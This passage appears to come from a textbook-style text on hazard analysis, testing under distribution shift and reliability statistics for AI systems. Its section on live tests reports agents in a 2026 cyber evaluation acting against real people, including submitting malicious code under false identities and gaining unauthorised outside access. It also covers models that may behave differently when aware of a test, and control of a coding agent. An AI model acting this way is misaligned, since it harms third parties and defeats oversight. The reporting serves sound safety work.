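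This makes the method usable at the benefits office. One loss there is a person with a valid claim going without income, and one unsafe control action is the agent suspending payment before the claimant's evidence has reached the file. This could happen without any fault if the office takes two days to scan posted letters and the agent screens a claim within seconds of its deadline. A more accurate language model would not help, because the letter is not yet in the file it reads.

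Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety. They argue that it helps analysts find hazards that build up from several small problems, include social causes, and connect each harm to someone who can reduce it, and that it gives them a basis for monitoring new hazards. Four people tried an early draft, and their comments led to clearer wording. The work is reasonable evidence that people can apply STPA to AI, but it does not establish that PHASE finds more hazards than another method, since the researchers carried out the case studies themselves and had no comparison group.

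Developers of the most advanced models have mostly relied on less structured methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a language-model agent working inside an AI company and identified ways the company's checks on the agent could come too late or rely on wrong information.

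Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a similar case, an AI coding agent with write access to its developer's own software. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Using STPA, they identified an unsafe control action in which the safety team orders the agent to stop only after it has done damage. This could happen even when the stop command works, if the team notices the problem promptly but needs several approvals, or if the warning waits in a queue.

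One study combined System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with two related methods. The first checks whether a written plan assigns every responsibility to someone. In AI developers' public documents, the study found a named authority that could expand an agent's use but none that could restrict it. The second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in people's work. One possible problem it identified was that a model upgrade could change an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring remained tuned to the old version.

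These findings are hypotheses about a generic company. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and could not confirm that any of the problems occur in practice. They discarded two of their initial patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Developers could check the rest against their own data, such as records of how long staff take to act on an alert.

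### Estimating probabilities

A list of scenarios does not show which ones matter most or whether the system meets its limit. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that assessors need to combine scenarios with estimates of likelihood and harm. Estimates made without scenarios leave out parts of the risk.

The nuclear industry has combined fault trees with event trees for decades, under the name probabilistic risk assessment. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the approach to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches according to whether each safeguard works. At the water works, it might start with a dangerous dose, then branch on whether the alarm sounds and then on whether staff close the outlet valve in time. Multiplying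 the probabilities along a branch gives the likelihood of the outcome at its end.

The calculation assumes that analysts can identify the failure modes in advance and find a probability for each. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended surroundings, reason opaquely and make mistakes that can look like correct answers. They describe an adaptation by Wisakanto and colleagues that replaces precise probabilities with bands. Assessors review the system's capabilities, knowledge and available actions, and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they ask what harm could follow if the system were very good at something, or if it were bad at it. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system, recording their assumptions and uncertainty.

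Even a wide range can be useful. Suppose the assessors at the water works can say only that the controller will choose a dangerous dose between once a year and once in 100 years. If staff miss one alarm in 100, overdoses will occur between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years. Only the most optimistic estimate meets the limit, and it leaves no allowance for sensor or pump faults. The operator therefore needs either much better evidence about the controller or another safeguard.

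It is not clear how far to trust such bands. Jackson and colleagues call the adapted method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, and their description includes no test of the method's accuracy. Carlucci and colleagues declined to estimate probabilities because, without operating data, the numbers would "give a false impression of quantitative grounding". A reviewer can ask where each number came from and whether the conclusion would still hold if that number were ten times worse.

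### How well the methods work

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson created STPA, and independent comparisons have had more mixed results.

Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system, which warns a driver and then brakes automatically. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 30 distinct hazards between them. FMEA missed at least nine that STPA found, including several in which the car brakes for no reason. STPA missed eight that FMEA found, including two serious failures in the handover between automatic and manual braking, which is surprising for a method designed to examine control. Some of the difference may come from the analysts, because different people carried out the two analyses and the one who used FMEA had 20 years of industry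 experience.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a more controlled comparison with 21 students in three groups. Each group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students using STPA produced 44% of all the software safety requirements reported, compared with 33% for FMEA and 23% for fault trees. These figures, which the researchers call "recall", add up to 100%, so they seem to compare how many requirements each method produced, not how much of a common list each one found. STPA also covered 70% of the types of requirement, compared with 60% for FMEA and 30% for fault trees. It took longest, at an average of 116 minutes, compared with 94 and 88 for the other two methods. The groups had two hours for each task, so some may have run out of time while using STPA.

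A longer list of risks is better only if its entries are correct and another analyst would find them too. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other methods that examine whole systems. The study tested whether the same person reached similar results on a second attempt and how well the results matched a reference. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods scored only weak to moderate on both tests, and the differences between their scores were not statistically significant.

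Using several analysts seems to help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied one of the other methods in that comparison. Individuals performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their answers. Experts reviewed the "false alarms", the risks that participants had listed but that were missing from the reference list, and concluded that some might be credible. Any score against a reference list is hard to interpret because the analysts who write the list can miss things too.

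There is little evidence on how much labour these analyses take. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google reported that identifying the defects they found before the incidents occurred "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That would be a large benefit for the labour involved, although it is easier to see how an analysis could have prevented an incident after the incident has happened. In everyday work, many analyses never get done. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, where staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight. Seven of the others failed for lack of time. HAZOP can also be slow for complex machines. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes that a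 version based on software diagrams generates many deviations to examine, and that an error in the diagrams can make the results misleading.

No method can prove that its list of failures is complete. FMEA covers every part on the parts list, but only the failures that the analyst thinks of. STPA covers four types of unsafe action for every command in the diagram, but the diagram may omit a command and the analyst still has to imagine the circumstances. In the case of Waymo's school-bus recall, an STPA table would have had an obvious place for "the car sets off too early", and an analyst could well have added "while waiting for a school bus". Foreseeing that a later software release would cause it would have been much harder. An assessor can reduce the chance of such gaps by combining methods, such as FMEA for the sensors and pumps and STPA for the commands, and by asking several people to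 work separately before they compare lists.

### Using language models to draft the analysis

Language models could reduce the work considerably. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders and 145 possible losses. The model helped them find 1,159 hazards within minutes, for under two dollars, and then merge these into 50. One was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. The researchers say they would not have anticipated this hazard without a systematic analysis.

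The example shows that a model can produce many ideas with little effort, but it doesn't show how many hazards the model missed, because the researchers had no independent list to compare with. Some of the 50 are hard to see as hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard. People still had to decide which ones mattered, and the researchers chose only three for detailed work on safeguards.

A larger trial did use a comparison. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed for the car industry, all involving a car that accelerates or drives when it should not. They gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5, descriptions of the situations in 1,000 test cases. The models had to describe the hazard and rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily the driver could prevent it. Under ISO 26262, these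 ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly but did badly at assigning the final safety level. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, the best model scored 0.261. A few simple rules, such as assuming the worst severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is present, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous error more common. They wrongly marked 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, up from 14.9%.

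Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts of the hazards as plausible, but the best average score for matching the engineers' chain of causes was 0.2 out of 1. In one case, the engineers described a car driving downhill towards another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle in front. This reads well but omits the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver could stop in time. The trial covered only one type of malfunction, and newer models may do better.

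For now, a model is more useful for suggesting entries than for deciding which ones are serious. Carlucci and colleagues used a model to draft loss scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. As a precaution, analysts can write their own list before seeing the model's. At the water works, they could then ask the model for circumstances they had missed, such as unusual flows, and check each suggestion with someone who runs the plant.

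### Recognising a form-filling analysis

A team can fill in every column of an FMEA or STPA table without learning anything about its system. The easiest sign to spot is that the analysis would fit another site equally well. "The sensor fails and the dose is wrong" could describe any water works, but only someone who had studied this one could write an entry about slow flow through the tank at night. Such missing context was also the typical fault in the hazard descriptions Wu and colleagues collected from language models, so reviewers may see more of it as teams use models to draft their tables.

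Omissions can also be signs of a weak analysis. If every entry begins with a broken part, the team has probably not considered delays, missing information or two functions that work against each other. If the analysis lists only the AI's commands, the team has left out staff, managers and suppliers. Suspiciously uniform scores are another sign. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of radiotherapy at a British centre, individual scores for half of 34 failure modes differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale before the group discussed them. A table with no recorded disagreement may mean that one person filled it in.

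The reviewer should also check what the analysis led to. A tester can check an entry that states how high the chlorine may rise and at what flow, but not one that ends in "staff will monitor the system". The reviewer can choose one serious hazard and trace it to a requirement, a test and a result, and ask the designers what they changed because of the analysis. If they changed nothing, either the design was unusually good or the team wrote the analysis after making the important decisions, and the dates on the documents will usually show which.

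## Testing behaviour in unfamiliar conditions

A learned system usually does best in conditions that were common in its training data, so testers who check the requirements from a hazard analysis focus on conditions that were rare or missing. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The inputs to a system can change. Suppose a storm makes a river muddier than at any time in a water treatment plant's records. Each kind of water still needs the same chemical dose as before, but the controller has no examples of water this muddy and has to extrapolate. The mix of inputs, P(x), has changed, while the chance of each outcome for a given input, P(y | x), has not. Records from more storms would help.

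Base rates can change too. Suppose the benefits office simplifies its form, and the share of invalid claims, P(y), falls from 1% to 0.5%. Valid and invalid claims look the same as before (P(x | y) is unchanged), so the agent still flags 90% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones. It now flags 900 invalid claims and 9,950 valid ones, so 11 in 12 flags are wrong, up from just over five in six. The office may not need to retrain the agent, but it should reconsider how many claims the agent flags and what happens after a flag.

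Third, the relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), can change. If a new law raises the earnings limit, some claims that used to be invalid become valid. The forms look the same as last year's, but the right answer is different. More of the old data would make the agent more confident in a rule that no longer applies.

### Tests on records and in simulation

Testers first use the operating conditions and the hazard analysis to list the conditions that matter, then check which of them the data cover. Counting rows can overstate that coverage. Three years of records at the water works contain 315,360 dose settings, and if the river was muddy for 12 days, 3,456 of those settings were for muddy water. If those 12 days came from four storms, however, the settings within each storm are nearly identical, so the controller effectively has only four examples. If all four storms came in summer,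 the data include no cold, muddy water. A reviewer should therefore ask how many separate storms the data contain.

Next, testers change the inputs slightly and inject faults into sensors and tools.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input, water works | Raises the muddiness reading by 2% | The dose changes very little |
| Changed input, benefits office | Submits the same claim with its documents in another order | The decision stays the same |
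| Fault, water works | Freezes the chlorine reading at 0.5 milligrams per litre | The conventional controller takes over before the dose becomes dangerous |
| Fault, benefits office | Makes the tax-record search return an empty page | The agent passes the claim to a clerk |

Testing a system by changing an input is easy because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that the answers before and after the change should match or be close. The test therefore can't detect a system that gives the same wrong answer both times. The altered inputs can also be unrealistic. For example, muddy water usually uses up more chlorine, so a tester who raises only the muddiness reading may create a combination of readings that no river would produce. Rabanser and colleagues turn tests of this sort into robustness scores for agents, and attack testers search for the most damaging change.

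Fault injection can show how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. The controller in the earlier example adds 0.5 milligrams per litre each time it sets the dose, until the reading recovers. If the reading is frozen at 0.5, the tenth increase, 45 minutes after the first, takes the dose past the plant's limit of five. The operator then knows how long staff or an automatic check would have to notice the fault. However, the test covers only faults that somebody thought of, usually one at a time. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists fault injection, stress tests and a way to hand control to a person among the checks that could show compliance with Article 15, but the list sets no pass mark.

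Testers simulate conditions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. The water works could test its controller on a thousand floods in a computer model of its tanks and pipes without sending bad water to anyone. The results depend on the model's accuracy. If its builders assumed that water always takes ten minutes to cross the tank, the controller will pass the simulated night tests but fail at night in the plant.

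To measure the simulator's error, testers can replay past storms in it and compare its chlorine levels with the recorded ones. Suppose they differ by up to 0.4 milligrams per litre. If chlorine peaks at 1.8 in a simulated storm, the real peak could be 2.2, which breaks the requirement to stay below 2. The error is probably larger for a flood worse than any in the records, and nobody can measure it.

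Engineers who train robots in simulation often vary the simulated physics at random, so that the robot cannot depend on one version of it. OpenAI trained a robot hand this way in 2019 to turn a Rubik's cube, changing the cube's size and friction, among other things, between simulated attempts. The skill carried over to a real hand, but the hand solved the hardest scrambles in only about one attempt in five.

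With language models, the gap can also arise because the model recognises the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Anthropic models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in its simulated tests, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated. A chlorine controller cannot recognise a test, so a good result in simulation is better evidence for the controller than for the benefits agent.

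### Testing at a new site

Testers often evaluate a model on data held back from its training. This does not show how the model will perform elsewhere, because the test data reflect the same instruments, habits and definitions as the training data. A hospital warning system used across the United States shows how much can change at a new site.

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a health software company, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer on patients the developer had not used. They compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with a record of who developed sepsis. Patients developed it in 2,552 of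 those stays.

The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

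Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. Singh explained in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the university's health policy institute (IHPI), that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 reflects both a new hospital and a new definition, so it does not measure distribution shift alone.

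The measured accuracy of a warning system can depend on when its scores are taken. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan and calculated the AUROC in three ways. It was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also left out scores from after clinicians had begun to test for sepsis or treat it. The model used treatments such as antibiotics as inputs, so a high score could reflect what the doctor had already done. Anyone reviewing a warning system should ask how it performs before staff know about the problem.

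Results for this first version also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and with more patients who had cancer or several illnesses at once.

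In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it was better at every site. But all four systems had retrained it first, so the study did not measure how well it works without retraining.

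Even after retraining, no single alert threshold suited every site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis. The figure was 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, despite a lower AUROC of 0.85, because sepsis was about three times as common there. A developer who quotes one AUROC for all customers doesn't give each hospital the information it needs to plan for false alarms.

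### Shadow mode

The four health systems were already acting on the second version's alerts when Wong and colleagues tested it, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt those orders. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

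In shadow mode, a system runs on live data and records its outputs, but nobody sees them, so they cannot affect decisions. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way during 198,494 visits to nine hospitals around Boston, after retraining it on those hospitals' earlier records. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The definition that gave 0.94 covered the fewest patients, and at the threshold the researchers chose for it, fewer than 7% of flags were correct, compared with 11.4% under the definition used to train the model. The AUROC under that training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early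 sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

Shadow mode cannot show what happens when people or machines act on the outputs. For example, the water controller overdoses at night because it keeps adding chlorine before the first increase reaches the sensor. In shadow mode, the conventional controller sets the real dose. The learned controller calculates each increase of 0.5 milligrams per litre from that real dose, so its 12 increases never add up to the overdose they would cause in use. The records would show that its dose is always slightly higher than the conventional controller's, which looks harmless. A simulator that reproduces the delay between dosing and the sensor reading could expose the fault.

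If clerks at the benefits office make the real decisions, the office can compare the agent's flags with their decisions, but this won't establish who was right, because clerks make mistakes too. Investigators should check a random sample that includes claims neither the agent nor the clerks questioned. Otherwise an invalid claim that both missed will count as a correct approval.

An agent is also harder to test in shadow mode than a program that produces a score. To finish a claim, it may need to request a missing payslip and read the reply. Blocking the request stops the agent from reaching the later steps, but allowing it sends a letter to a real claimant. Testers usually have to simulate the outside world at that point, so the test again depends on how closely the simulation matches reality.

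### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Because no test list is complete, designers often add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs during use. When it flags one, the system abstains, which means it takes no action and passes the decision to a person or another system. The water works might switch to the conventional controller, and the benefits office might pass the claim to a clerk.

The simplest detector checks whether each reading lies within the range in the training records. This misses unusual combinations, such as low flow with muddy water, where each condition may be common but the two may never have occurred together. A better detector measures how far the whole set of readings lies from past sets, allowing for how the readings usually move together. Designers can also train several models separately on the same records and have the system abstain when their predictions disagree, since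 the predictions tend to agree where there were many examples. A model's confidence score can also be used, provided designers have checked it against how often the model is right.

All of these detectors trade missed cases against false alarms. If a detector at the water works wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary readings, it will hand over control almost three times a day. Staff may then raise its threshold or switch it off. At the benefits office, abstaining on 5% of claims would send 10,000 a year to clerks, and people with unusual circumstances would wait longest.

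Epic's second version uses a basic form of abstention. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. This advice is sensible, but Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the patients met the criteria for sepsis before they had a usable score. An accuracy figure that leaves out the cases on which a system abstained can overstate how well it serves patients. A reviewer should ask how many cases the system abstained on and what happened to them.

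Detectors can also fail without raising an alarm. After the change in the earnings limit, the benefits agent's inputs would look familiar, so a detector that examines only inputs would find nothing wrong. Models trained on the same records can agree on a wrong answer, much as Ariane 5's two identical units failed together. Testers can try a detector only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, so a high detection rate in testing may not hold for inputs they did not anticipate.

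A system may detect an unfamiliar condition and still fail to respond safely. In the flooded-lane recall of 2026, Waymo's cars could detect the water and slow down but might not stop. On a fast road, stopping may be dangerous too. Testers therefore have to check the whole sequence from the unfamiliar input to a safe condition, including whether the fallback can handle the input that the main system could not. For example, if a dirty sensor misleads an AI system that controls chlorine dosing, switching to a conventional controller that relies on the same sensor would not help.

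### Live tests and containment

Eventually a system has to run with real effects, and from then on a failed test can hurt someone. This can happen even when the testers believe they are running a simulation.

In July 2026, UK AISI tested how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

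In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm but judged that several attempts had come close to succeeding and failed only because people were vigilant. The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alert exposed it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

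No agent broke out of its test environment. The testers had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, less capable models and did not revisit that judgement in time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route, but similar behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online. The runs were therefore not fully independent, and the rate of 10 in 122 does not reliably indicate how often this would happen elsewhere.

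Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Dismissing such behaviour because "the model knew it was a test" assumes that the model can tell a test from reality.

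Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. Each model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which the first search had missed.

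The limits on a live test should therefore work whatever the model does, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also concludes. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had tightened internet access, added monitoring during each run and changed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of the paused tests. Tighter limits make a test less like real use, so testers have to decide which connections the result depends on and justify each one.

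For its first live trial, the benefits office could give the agent an account that cannot suspend payments or change bank details, and have a clerk send any letters. Before the trial, someone should try those actions from the agent's account and confirm that they fail. The water works could send the first treated water to a separate tank that drains to waste, and let treated water into the main only after the controller has handled slow night-time flow.

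## Measuring reliability and the amount of testing needed

Suppose the learned controller at the water works makes 90,000 decisions in a trial of just over ten months, and none of them results in an unsafe dose. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a fault that causes one unsafe dose in 200,000 decisions would probably not appear in a trial this long. The operator needs to know how high the true rate could be.

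### The rule of three

If each decision has the same chance p of being unsafe, and the decisions are independent, the chance of n safe decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

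p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For the water works, it gives an upper limit of 3/90,000, or one unsafe dose in 30,000. At 105,120 doses a year, that is 3.5 unsafe doses a year. The true figure could be far lower, but if it were higher than 3.5, the trial would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no unsafe doses. The operator can use this limit to decide how much protection the plant's other safeguards must provide.

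The 3 in the formula applies to 95% confidence and a trial with no failures. For 99% confidence, still with no failures, it becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 if the trial had one failure and to 6.3 if it had two.

Teams often fix a fault as soon as a trial exposes it, then continue the same count of decisions. But the fix creates a new version, and the earlier decisions are evidence about the old one. Restarting the count after each fix avoids this error, but a team that runs enough trials can still pass one by chance. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 30,000 decisions and none of the fixes makes any difference. Each trial of 90,000 decisions has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so after 14 trials the team has about an even chance of at least one such result. If it reports only that trial, the result looks the same as a success at the first attempt. The records should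 therefore include every trial the team started, including those it abandoned.

### When trials are not independent

Successive doses at the water works are far from independent, because the river changes little in five minutes. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that the correlation between one decision and the next is r = 0.9, and that it fades steadily, to 0.81 for decisions two steps apart, 0.73 for three, and so on. The effective number of trials is then:

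n × (1 − r)/(1 + r) = 90,000 × 0.1/1.9 ≈ 4,700

With 4,700 trials, the rule of three gives a limit of about one in 1,600, or 67 unsafe doses a year instead of 3.5. Statisticians designed the formula for estimating averages, so it is only approximate for rare failures. The correlation between failures is also hard to know, because a trial without failures provides no data on it. Testers have to substitute something they can measure, such as how similar successive dosing errors are.

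For rare conditions, n is the number of separate events, so if the controller handled four storms during the trial, n is four. The shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for such a small n, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, on the failure rate. A controller that fails in half of all storms would still have about a 6% chance of handling all four. Another ten months of clear water would lower the overall limit but provide no further evidence about storms. The operator should calculate a limit for each condition that matters and focus testing on the conditions with the highest limits.

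### Very low failure rates

The water works accepts one harmful overdose in 10,000 years. To show by testing alone that the controller meets this target, the operator would need about 30,000 years without an overdose. If 500 water works ran identical controllers, they would need 60 years, during which nobody could change the software. A simulator would be faster, but nobody could check its accuracy for events this rare.

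Civil aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, 1993) shows that if software has run for some period without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence that the software will run for the next ten years without failing, and almost no evidence that it will do so for the next thousand. The paper also considers other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and the record of similar products, and concludes that it can help but cannot justify claims as strong as the aviation target.

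Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, assuming the rate was close to the human one.

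These results limit what anyone can establish by counting failures. A system may still be safe, and evidence of safety can also come from other sources, such as calculations based on its design. For example, an engineer who fits a valve too narrow to pass a dangerous dose of chlorine can calculate the most it will let through. No comparable calculation is available for the learned controller.

### Waymo's crash record

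Waymo's safety data cover about 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The cars drove these miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 841 fewer crashes.

The company publishes differences and percentages, from which readers can estimate the totals. For example, if 841 is 82% of the human figure, that figure is about 1,026.

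| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,026 | About 185 | 841 fewer (82%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 435 | About 78 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 55 fewer (95%) |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). It counts only miles driven with nobody at the wheel, and includes crashes regardless of fault. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, it multiplies the average crash rate of drivers in the same areas by the distance its cars drove. Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so Waymo also publishes a "dynamic" benchmark, which gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

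Counting crashes regardless of fault is sensible, because blame is often disputed and a good driver avoids some crashes that others would have caused. Injuries are harder to compare fairly, because Waymo has to report its crashes, while many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Any correction for these unreported crashes is an estimate. Airbag deployments are less likely to go unreported, so it is reassuring that they also show a reduction of 82%.

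Beating the average driver does not show that the cars match a careful and competent one, which is the standard that British law aims for. The result also applies only to the kinds of road where Waymo collected the data. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. According to Waymo, an edition of the data hub covering the period to December 2025 used human crash rates for surface streets. That edition therefore could not show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways.

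The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison covering about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its 68% and Waymo's 82% measure different things. Although Waymo's combined crash rate for the four cities was lower than the human rate, its rate in Austin was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

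The evidence on serious injuries is strong even though it rests on about three crashes. A fleet whose true average was nine over this distance could plausibly have had only three by luck, but nine would still be about 85% below the human figure. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo (2026) groups them with serious injuries. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused or suffered only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. With one death, the upper limit on its rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human average.

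Cars that have far fewer serious crashes will probably cause fewer deaths. But this is an inference, and it could be wrong if the cars had a rare fault that was unusually deadly, such as driving past a stopped school bus. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so they provide less evidence about next month's release than the total suggests.

### Why an average success rate is not enough

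An average doesn't show how failures are spread. Suppose two agents at the benefits office each complete 90% of claims correctly. The first has a 10% chance of failing on every claim, regardless of its contents, so its chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The second always succeeds with typed documents and always fails with handwritten ones, which make up a tenth of claims. The office can discover this by testing and send handwritten claims to a clerk. The office can't do the same for the first agent, because nothing distinguishes the claims that agent will get wrong.

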